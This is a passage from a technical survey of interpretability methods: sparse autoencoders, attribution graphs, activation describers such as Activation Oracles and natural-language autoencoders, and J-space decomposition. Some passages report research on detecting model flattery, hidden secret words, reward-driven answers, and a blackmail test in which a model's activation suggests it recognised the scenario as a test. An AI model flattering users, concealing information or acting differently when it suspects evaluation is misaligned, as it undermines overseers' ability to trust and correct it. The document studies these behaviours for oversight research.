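The encoder may output a strength of 5 for feature 41,207, but unlike a J-lens vector, which belongs to a known token, this feature has no name. To label it, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. Large dictionaries have too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels.

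Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 features from each dictionary. For each feature, they showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked for a short description. They then assembled 100 test passages, 50 that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that did not. A separate GPT-4o-mini received only the description and predicted which of these passages would activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5. Features from a fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 on average.

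A label can score well on this test even if it describes the feature poorly. Suppose a feature responds to two unrelated things, one of which accounts for 35 of its 50 activating passages. A label that names only that one would correctly classify those 35 passages and all 50 random ones, scoring 0.85, but it would miss 30 percent of the passages that activate the feature. A label that is too broad can also score well. "Sport" would separate passages about one basketball player from random text almost as well as the player's name would.

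In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a feature of the first kind while studying how an 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The feature was active on "Michael Jordan" but responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A label based on its strongest examples would presumably mention synergy, which would fit those examples well but wouldn't help explain what the feature is doing in a sentence about basketball.

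Arithmetic is one of the few areas where researchers can check a label completely. Ameisen and colleagues ran a model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. They had earlier labeled one feature as meaning that a sum ends in 5, based on what followed it in ordinary text examples. The full set of additions showed that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A feature for sums ending in 5 would also be active for 7 + 8. They made many such mistakes and expect labels to be much worse in areas with less clear-cut categories, such as the many kinds of refusal. They also found that labels written by people were generally more reliable than automated ones. An SAE readout can therefore be wrong because the dictionary contains the wrong directions or because the labels misdescribe the right ones.

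### Attribution graphs

A list of active features, like any list of concepts, does not show whether "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" are steps of an inference or separate associations. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to try to distinguish the two.

An SAE describes the activations before and after an MLP but not the computation in between, so following that computation requires a different kind of dictionary. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored the transcoder, which takes the input of an MLP and reconstructs its output from a few active features. Researchers can then put the transcoder in the MLP's place and follow the computation from feature to feature. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest dictionary for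 an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average and a reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, they used 30 million features, with 235 active on average and an error of 21.7 percent.

When transcoders simply replace all the MLPs, the errors accumulate. The 18-layer model with its MLPs replaced chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, although the researchers had left out prompts where the original was very confident. To study a single prompt, they therefore add a correction at every layer and position for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also hold the original attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed. The output then matches the original exactly, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

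A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the strength of the earlier feature and w_{s→t} is the weight of all the direct paths from it to the later feature. If a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it adds 2 to the input of "Texas". The later feature's whole input is the sum of the contributions from all earlier features, tokens and corrections. Because a full graph can have millions of these links, the researchers remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.

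*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The researchers grouped related features by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features for saying a capital. The "Texas" and capital features both feed into features for saying "Austin". The researchers think this two-step route exists alongside a shortcut.

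They then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left the features for saying a capital largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases, including this one, from those successes, and even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

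Holding attention fixed causes many of the failures. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question, it also doesn't show how the model picked the correct option. Reconstruction error can also hide the computation. In a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes above the scrambled words were corrections for this error, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

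A more basic problem is that a transcoder may reach the right output through a different computation from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose true computation is known. The transcoder rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. There is preliminary evidence of the same problem in real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. In the Dallas example, this bias would tend to hide the "Texas" step, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the step exists. The shortcut is more doubtful, because a two-step computation rewritten by the transcoder could look just like a shortcut.

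### Splitting, absorption and the random seed

Reading features as concepts also assumes that there is one feature for each concept. Ameisen and colleagues checked this with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". A general feature for saying "during" would be active on all twelve, but no feature was. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features became more specialized as the dictionary grew, a pattern called feature splitting. The narrower features may be meaningful, for instance if they represent different contexts in which people say "during". Someone looking for the general concept will still have to find and group them, as Lindsey and colleagues did by hand.

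Absorption is more of a problem because it produces false negatives. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S fails to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. The sparsity rule encourages this. Let "starts with S" and "short" be perpendicular directions of length one, each present with strength 1. With λ = 1, the L1 penalty for two separate features is 2. A single feature halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same activation with strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. Under TopK, the single feature frees a place for another feature. Since "short" always starts with S, the combined feature never causes an error.

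A probe can still find the information about the first letter in the activation; it is missing only from the list of active features. A researcher who watches a single feature for "deception" could therefore miss the kinds of deception that are common enough to have their own features. To check for absorption, researchers can train a probe for the concept and look for texts where the probe detects the concept, the general feature is inactive, and another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe.

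The dictionary also depends on chance. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs with the same design and training data but different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. This is a problem for safety work, where the concepts of interest may well be rare. If one dictionary has no feature for a concept, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Combining dictionaries from several seeds makes the results more robust but takes correspondingly more compute.

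### Tests with known answers and random baselines

This much variation in the dictionary raises the question of whether SAEs find directions that the model uses. Nobody knows which directions a real model uses, so Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial activations. Each had 100 entries and was a sum of about 20 directions drawn from a known set of 3,200. They trained four types of SAE and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

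When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three types reproduced about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these, BatchTopK, applies the limit k as an average over a batch of activations, and it came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types reproduced about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

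Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right features. Korznikov and colleagues expect real activations to be harder still, because real concepts are correlated and the artificial ones were independent. But the artificial problem is harder in another way, because its active concepts interfere with each other more. By the earlier estimate of √(k/d), the interference is 0.45 for 20 active concepts in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.26 for 160 active concepts in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The low recovery rates may therefore not apply to real models.

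On real activations, the researchers compared trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. One version had fixed random feature directions and learned only the rest. Another had a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

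The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as the trained ones. They reproduced 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for the trained SAEs, and their labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. They also matched or beat the trained SAEs on a test of editing facts. The test transfers feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model's output then places Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken in Paris.

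However, the soft-frozen version can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in magnitude. The fully frozen versions are therefore the stricter comparison. They reproduced only 58 to 60 percent of the variance. On fact editing they scored roughly 0.57 to 0.63, against 0.72 to 0.74 for a trained SAE. With the random encoder, only about 30 percent of the features had labels that scored above 0.7.

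The fully frozen versions compared best with trained SAEs on sparse probing, where a classifier has to detect a concept, such as a person's profession, from a single feature. With 225 active features, an SAE with random directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of features will match a given concept by chance. Finding one feature that tracks a concept is therefore not good evidence that training discovered it.

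In a related experiment, Heap and colleagues randomized the model instead of the SAE. Their 2025 paper, which Korznikov and colleagues cite, is titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A randomly initialized model has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, so a feature can respond consistently to a word or topic. A sensible label therefore doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

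Other work from 2025 tested whether SAEs are useful in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on probing, while Wu and colleagues and Smith and colleagues looked at downstream applications, such as steering a model's output. Korznikov and colleagues summarize this work as showing that SAEs generalized poorly across tasks and underperformed in applications. The result is not very surprising for probing, since an SAE, unlike a probe, learns its features without being trained for the task.

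### The case for dictionaries in 2026

Defenders of the method reply that these comparisons leave out its main purpose. A probe can only test for a concept someone has already thought of. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simple probes may be enough once there is a hypothesis, but they expect that finding the right one will often be the hardest part, and increasingly so as models become more capable. They say that when the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes. They also report that many of their findings surprised them. For example, before Haiku started the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break. But they did not record their expectations in advance, and they acknowledge that their surprise is subjective.

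Barez and colleagues likewise recommend SAEs for exploring what a model represents, and probes or other supervised methods when the concept is known. They advise treating a dictionary as one of several possible approximate decompositions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs and explicitly say they are not rejecting SAEs themselves.

That criticism has since gained support. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of the quality measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite. Two of them, which remove features and check whether the damage is limited to the intended concept, failed badly. At some settings, their scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four slightly different SAE designs with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores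 reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On several others, a different design scored best for each seed. The most reliable measure of quality was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

These results also affect how to interpret the comparison with random baselines. Chanin estimates that on the five-dataset probing test, with one feature per concept, the scores of two single runs must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is trustworthy. Korznikov and colleagues reported 0.72 for trained SAEs and 0.69 for their baselines, a smaller difference, so the test may have been too noisy to show a real advantage. For fact editing, Chanin puts the threshold at 0.004. Trained SAEs beat fully frozen ones by more than 0.09 on that task, which suggests that training does find something useful for editing.

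More researchers can now try the method themselves. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced open cross-layer transcoders for small Llama and Gemma models, support for them in a free circuit-tracing tool, and a video course by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the start-up Goodfire. The method is still hard to scale. Barez and colleagues cite a figure of about 3,800 GPU-hours for a full set of cross-layer transcoders for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and the number of transcoder parameters grows with the square of the number of layers.

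## Having a language model describe an activation in sentences

Lenses and dictionaries return lists that don't show how their entries are related, and attribution graphs recover these relations for only some prompts. Other methods give the activation to a language model, which describes it in plain English. We call this model the describer and the model under study the target. The describer is usually a copy of the target.

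A describer can make things up. It is fluent and has learned a lot about the world, so it can produce a believable sentence whether or not the activation contains what the sentence describes. How serious this problem is depends largely on what the describer's training rewards.

### Completing a prompt without training

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) and SelfIE (Chen and colleagues, 2024) don't train the describer. The researcher runs the target on a text and copies one activation. The researcher then prompts the describer for the information, with a phrase such as "The name of the city is", and inserts the activation into the describer's forward pass. The describer's continuation is the readout (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025). Biran and colleagues used this kind of procedure to find John Lennon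 in the model's activations on their question about "Imagine".

Without training, the describer isn't rewarded for reading activations accurately. The method relies on the describer having the same weights as the target, so that its layers can use the inserted activation much as they would use their own. Researchers don't know in advance which layer should receive the activation, so in tests of Patchscopes they typically try every layer and count the readout as correct if any of the outputs contains the answer.

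This makes it easy to succeed by luck. If Llama 3.1 8B gets one attempt for each of its 32 layers, and each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of producing the answer by accident, at least one will succeed 81 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the number of attempts probably matters. When Li and colleagues allowed only one, from layer 15 into the first layer, the average score on simple factual questions fell from 0.38 to about 0.10. Some of that drop may have occurred because the first layer is a poor place to insert an activation.

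### Learning to answer questions

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the describer on questions with known answers. The activations come from conversations that begin with a system prompt, a set of instructions telling the assistant how to behave, for example like a pirate. The describer receives these activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and is trained to give the answer that follows from the instructions.

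Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a describer meant for any question. Its prompt contains the layer number, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and the question. After the describer's second layer, the researchers add the target's activation v to the describer's own activation h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), the formula adds (6, 8). It would add the same vector if v were (30, 40), so the describer receives the direction of the activation v but not its length.

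The training set has about a million examples. Besides the LatentQA questions, it includes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive, and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones the activations belong to. The prediction task is easy to scale because any text can supply examples. But all of this training rewards the right answer however the describer reaches it, and predicting earlier tokens directly rewards recovering the input text. A describer that has recovered the text can answer many questions from that text, without interpreting anything else in the activation.

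Predictive concept decoders, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, first pass the activation through a small set of learned concepts, so the describer has to base its answer on those concepts.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Question-based training requires known answers, and nobody has them for what a model represents but never writes. The natural-language autoencoder (NLA) avoids the need for known answers by using the activation as the training target. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

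An NLA consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one activation h in place of a token's starting vector and writes a description z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads z and returns a vector ĥ. The verbalizer's reward is essentially

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

This method resembles a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of feature strengths. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

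Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance that the reconstructions reproduce. If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5 and the reconstructions' average squared error is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This step alone brings the share to about 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this starting style, and a limit of about 500 tokens prevents it from copying out a long input in full.

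### One activation described

Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 has just written "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" as the first line of a rhyming couplet, and we want to interpret the activation at the line break. At the same point in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". A list of active concepts containing "rabbit", "habit" and "carrot" doesn't show whether a rabbit has already appeared in the poem, whether the model plans to end the next line with "rabbit", or who grabs the carrot. According to the NLA's description of the Opus 4.6 activation, the next line will probably complete a joke about a rabbit, and the rabbit steals and eats the carrots.

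The difference between sentences and lists of words matters more in safety tests. In one, Opus 4.6 has the chance to blackmail an engineer but doesn't. A description of an activation from its response contains the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A list with "scenario" and "manipulate" would fit equally well if the model were planning to manipulate the engineer. Sentences can also express concepts that take several tokens to name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the basic J-lens can't represent these concepts.

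The description of the poem also mentions a header, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. The rabbit could also be a guess, since "carrot" and "grab it" would suggest one to most readers. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the activation. Opus 4.6 then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

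Such a vector might just promote words like "mouse", so the researchers ran a second test in which the edit did not name the outcome. A user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common. The researchers see this as evidence that the description captures a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, in which adding a vector built from the edit may work like adding a sentence about a penalty to the prompt. In that case, the experiment shows that the model's internal state affects its choice, but the state could represent the instructions rather than a belief.

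### How much the text alone explains

The simplest control gives a model the same text and question without the activation. Li and colleagues ran this control on factual questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate describers, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, a LatentQA describer averaged 0.64 over six kinds of fact, and the same model also scored 0.64 from the text alone. With Ministral 8B, the describer scored 0.61 and the text-only version scored 0.68. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with Llama and 0.27 with Ministral.

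They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations and then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. When the reconstruction used the activations of all tokens, the average was again 0.64. So we can't tell from a high score on these questions whether LatentQA describers do anything other than recover the text, though this result doesn't prove that they work that way.

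A stricter control uses facts that appear nowhere in the text. Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of made-up people, then gave it prompts containing only a name. When the facts matched the name's usual associations, a LatentQA describer gave the right country of origin 72 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3 percent. With invented names and attributes, both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes, even though the target had learned them.

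The most damaging result comes from the reverse experiment, in which the describer had learned the invented facts and the target had not. A faithful describer should have scored zero, but the LatentQA describer gave the invented answer 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of this may be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. Li and colleagues conclude that describers often report their own knowledge instead of the target's.

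### Evidence that describers read more than the text

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts on their own set of 100 made-up people. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without training to about 14 percent with the full training set. It reached 35 percent on Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the amount of training data made no clear difference there. They point out that the target models' knowledge was fragile, since the models answered over 80 percent of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. Linear probes had reached only 25 percent on a related dataset.

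Tests with secret words give clearer evidence, because the word does not appear in the prompts and a describer can't get it by recovering the text. Researchers had fine-tuned twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about a different secret word without ever saying it. Activation Oracles named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method, which used the logit lens.

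*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns this into a direct control by running three such models, all fine-tuned from the same base model, on the same text. The verbalizer gives three different answers, which can only come from differences in the activations. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) builds a similar test into its readout, which ranks candidate phrases. It keeps the candidates fixed, swaps in another activation and checks whether the ranking changes. Subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's removes most of the text's contribution. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used these differences as input and recovered the secret word for most models, but it did not match the best existing methods at detecting broader misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning.

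Describers can therefore extract information that isn't in the text, but that doesn't make them dependable. In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda criticized Activation Oracles for vague and invented answers and reported near-chance results on tasks such as detecting flattery. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), including Nanda, responded in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They trace part of the poor performance to how the tests scored answers. On one flattery test, the original Oracle was right only 50 percent of the time because it nearly always answered "no". But when a flattering case was compared with a non-flattering one, the Oracle's score for "yes" relative to "no" was higher for the flattering case 83 percent of the time.

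Bauer and colleagues also changed the training. Their new questions are about the later part of a model's written reasoning, but the describer receives only activations from the earlier part, so it cannot answer just by recovering the earlier text. On their own benchmark, where chance is 0, the full set of changes raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435. The improved Oracles still often produce made-up details. One simple remedy is to sample ten answers and keep an answer only if at least eight agree on it. In a hidden-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but fewer than a fifth of the cases passed the filter. The filter would not remove a wrong guess that the describer makes every time.

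### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

NLA descriptions seem less likely to be made up, since they have to carry enough information to rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that this doesn't require them to be true. A false sentence can still identify the activation if the reconstructor has learned which activations usually go with it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training. Most of these claims are related to the text's topic. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, one description named a historical work that the passage doesn't mention. Deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. Claims about general themes, and claims that recur at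 neighbouring tokens, are more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's thinking is true.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post on the Alignment Forum, shows with a more drastic test that an NLA can reconstruct activations well even when almost all its statements are implausible. The test started training from deliberately bad guesses, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. After training, 99.3 percent of the NLA's statements were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an NLA with a normal start. Even with the normal start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21 to 7.6 percent. These figures measure plausibility, not truth, and the post leaves open whether the result holds at larger scale.

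Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which rules out codes that depend on exact wording. These tests would not catch an NLA that consistently describes recipes as dogs, because the descriptions would still be about dogs after the changes.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well a released NLA separates true from false descriptions, using its own reconstructor to score them. A description of the right activation scored higher than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim replaced by a false one only 60.2 percent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing given the standard error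 of 6.7 points. The real figure may be somewhat better, because the test assumes the original description is true, and the reconstructor shouldn't be expected to score the original higher when the replaced claim was already false.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward for statements that another model could verify. The reward made descriptions vague and hedged when used throughout training, but substantially improved their accuracy when used only for a short final phase. They also found that scores for naming the technique behind a mental calculation, or for dating a piece of prose, rose early in training and later fell while reconstruction continued to improve.

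Their most encouraging result came from asking Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. They gave it either the text or NLA descriptions of a few activations from its own reading of that text. Under almost all of 32 phrasings, it was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text alone. The text contained the information, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 inferred it better from the text alone, but Qwen apparently encoded it without being able to report it. An NLA can therefore reveal content that the target model may not be able to verbalize, whereas the J-lens is designed specifically to find content the model is disposed to say.

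The transcript alone may still be enough to predict a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested how well different methods predict whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Several activation-based methods, including NLAs, did no better than a baseline that used only the transcript.

### Cost and grounding compared with the lenses

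A lens can use the wrong directions, but it always applies the same fixed calculation to the activation, so it can't invent details, such as a header that a poem doesn't have. Language models that describe activations lack this guarantee. Their output is more expressive, but most of them need more compute per reading.

| Method | One-time cost | Cost per reading | What ties the output to the activation |
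|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | One matrix multiplication | A fixed calculation |
| J-lens | About 4 million backward passes (1,000 passages, activations with 4,096 entries) | Two matrix multiplications | A fixed calculation |
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | None | A short generated text, often one per layer | Shared weights only |
| Activation Oracle | 10 GPU-hours (8-billion-parameter model) | A short generated answer | Training on questions with known answers |
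| NLA | About 580 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning (27-billion-parameter model) | About 500 generated tokens | Reconstruction during training |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, because each reading takes so much compute. Bazzani and Mossing averaged neighbouring activations so that one description could cover a longer stretch. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread across tokens. In the hidden-word models, descriptions name the word mostly at the start of the assistant's reply, so averaging over more tokens dilutes that information. When a model makes up a fact and writes several sentences about it, the signs of fabrication are present throughout, so averaging over more tokens finds them more often, until the average extends beyond the made-up passage.

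## Counting the active concepts and measuring their share of the variance

A J-lens readout scores every token in the vocabulary, so it has no natural cutoff between active and inactive concepts. Researchers have to choose one before they can count the active concepts. To measure what share of the activation those concepts make up, they also have to define the total.

To count the concepts active in an activation, we can write it as a sum of J-lens vectors and count the terms, but we first need a rule for choosing the sum. A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors typically span the whole space. We can therefore write any activation, even one that has nothing to do with words, as a sum of J-lens vectors in infinitely many ways. Some of these sums have a few terms and others have thousands.

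### The J-space as a union of cones

The rule in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is sparsity. It allows only a few J-lens vectors at a time, each in a nonnegative amount. For any choice of k vectors, we take every sum

c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + … + c_k v_k, with each c_i ≥ 0

These sums form a cone. With one vector, the cone is a ray from the origin, and with two, it is the wedge between two rays. The J-space is the union of the cones for all possible choices of k vectors. The point in the J-space nearest to an activation is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is its non-J-space component.

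Each member of the J-space combines at most k J-lens vectors, but the sum of two members can need up to 2k, so the J-space is not a subspace despite its name. The Anthropic researchers call the value of k somewhat arbitrary and use 10, 16 or 25 depending on the experiment. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) treats the limit of 25 as part of the definition.

The formal appendix of the Anthropic paper is inconsistent. Its text describes cones of nonnegative sums, but its formulas use the span of each set of vectors, which also includes sums with negative amounts. The choice can change the number of active vectors. For example, suppose two made-up J-lens vectors in four dimensions are v_spider = (1, 0, 0, 0) and v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). In the span, the best description of the activation (3, −1, 0, 9) is 3.75 units of "spider" and −1.25 units of "ant", so two vectors are active.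 In the cone, it is 3 units of "spider" and no "ant", so only one is active. The nonnegative version makes more sense for a list of active concepts, since a negative amount of "ant" would mean that the model is disposed against saying the word.

The appendix also proposes a way to compare two such sets, for example J-spaces built from different vocabularies. For each activation, one measures the distance to the nearest point in each set. The sets count as close if these two distances are nearly equal across the activations the model produces. One can use this measure to compare the original J-space with a larger one that includes vectors for longer phrases. However, two sets can be equally far from an activation while capturing different parts of it. For example, if every activation is (1, 1), the ray along (1, 0) and the ray along (0, 1) are at distance zero by this measure, although they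 share only the origin.

### Finding the active vectors

Checking every possible choice is hopeless. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 10^100 different sets of 25. The Anthropic researchers use gradient pursuit instead, a standard algorithm that builds the set one vector at a time:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Take the inner product of the remainder with every J-lens vector, and add the vector with the largest one to the active set.
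3. Adjust the amounts of all vectors in the active set to make the remainder shorter, without letting any amount fall below zero.
4. Subtract the new sum from the activation to get the new remainder.
5. Return to step 2 until the set has k vectors.

For the activation h = (3, 1, 0, 9) and the two vectors above, the raw scores (the inner products with h) are 3 for "spider" and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 for "ant". The algorithm first picks "spider", in the amount 3, which leaves the remainder (0, 1, 0, 9). The inner product of "ant" with this remainder is only 0.8, but it is positive, so the algorithm adds "ant" to the set.

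The amounts now need adjusting because the two vectors overlap. To match the first two entries of h, the amounts a of "spider" and b of "ant" must satisfy a + 0.6b = 3 and 0.8b = 1, which gives b = 1.25 and a = 2.25. The amount of "spider" falls from 3 to 2.25 because "ant" now supplies part of the first entry. Gradient pursuit is named for how it adjusts the amounts, which is by moving them in the direction that shortens the remainder fastest. This takes less computation than solving the equations. A single move here would give a = 3 and b = 0.8, and further moves would approach a = 2.25 and b = 1.25.

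The raw scores make "ant" look almost as strong as "spider", but the decomposition gives it little more than half the amount it gives "spider". For the activation (3, 0, 0, 9), "ant" would still have a raw score of 1.8, only because its vector resembles that of "spider", but its amount in the decomposition would be zero. The decomposition therefore usually gives a less redundant list than taking the highest-scoring tokens. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both methods to interpret a direction. Pursuit finds a small set of tokens that rebuilds the direction, and ranking shows which tokens score highest and lowest on it.

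The choice between a sparse decomposition and a simpler list of top tokens can change a result. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. Two of their results from a list of the top eight tokens disappeared when they repeated the measurements with their own version of the sparse decomposition.

Even with a fixed algorithm, the count depends on the vocabulary. Suppose there is also a token "bug" whose vector has length one and points in the direction (3, 1, 0, 0). Its raw score is √10, about 3.16, so the algorithm picks it first. "Bug" alone then accounts for everything that "spider" and "ant" accounted for together, so the count drops from two to one even though the activation hasn't changed.

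### Length and variance

The squared length of h is 9 + 1 + 0 + 81 = 91. "Spider" alone explains 9/91 of it, or 9.9 percent, and both vectors together explain 10/91, or 11 percent. The remaining 81/91 comes from the 9 in the last entry, where both vectors are zero.

A share of squared length is different from a share of variance. Variance is the average squared distance of activations from their mean, so anything that is the same in every activation adds length but no variance. Suppose half of all activations are (3, 1, 0, 9) and the other half are (0, 0, 0, 9). Their mean is (1.5, 0.5, 0, 9), and their variance is 2.5. All of it comes from the first two entries, so "spider" and "ant" account for 100 percent of the variance. If the last entry is instead 9 or −9 with equal probability, it adds 81 to the variance, and the share of the two concepts falls to 2.5/83.5, or 3 percent, even though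 they are as strong as before.

In real models, a few entries of an activation can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest, as Ostrow and colleagues pointed out. If such an entry hardly changes, subtracting the mean removes most of it. If it changes a lot, it dominates the variance whether or not it carries anything of interest. The Anthropic paper's description of its measurement on whole activations doesn't specify whether the mean was subtracted first.

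### How many vectors do better than chance

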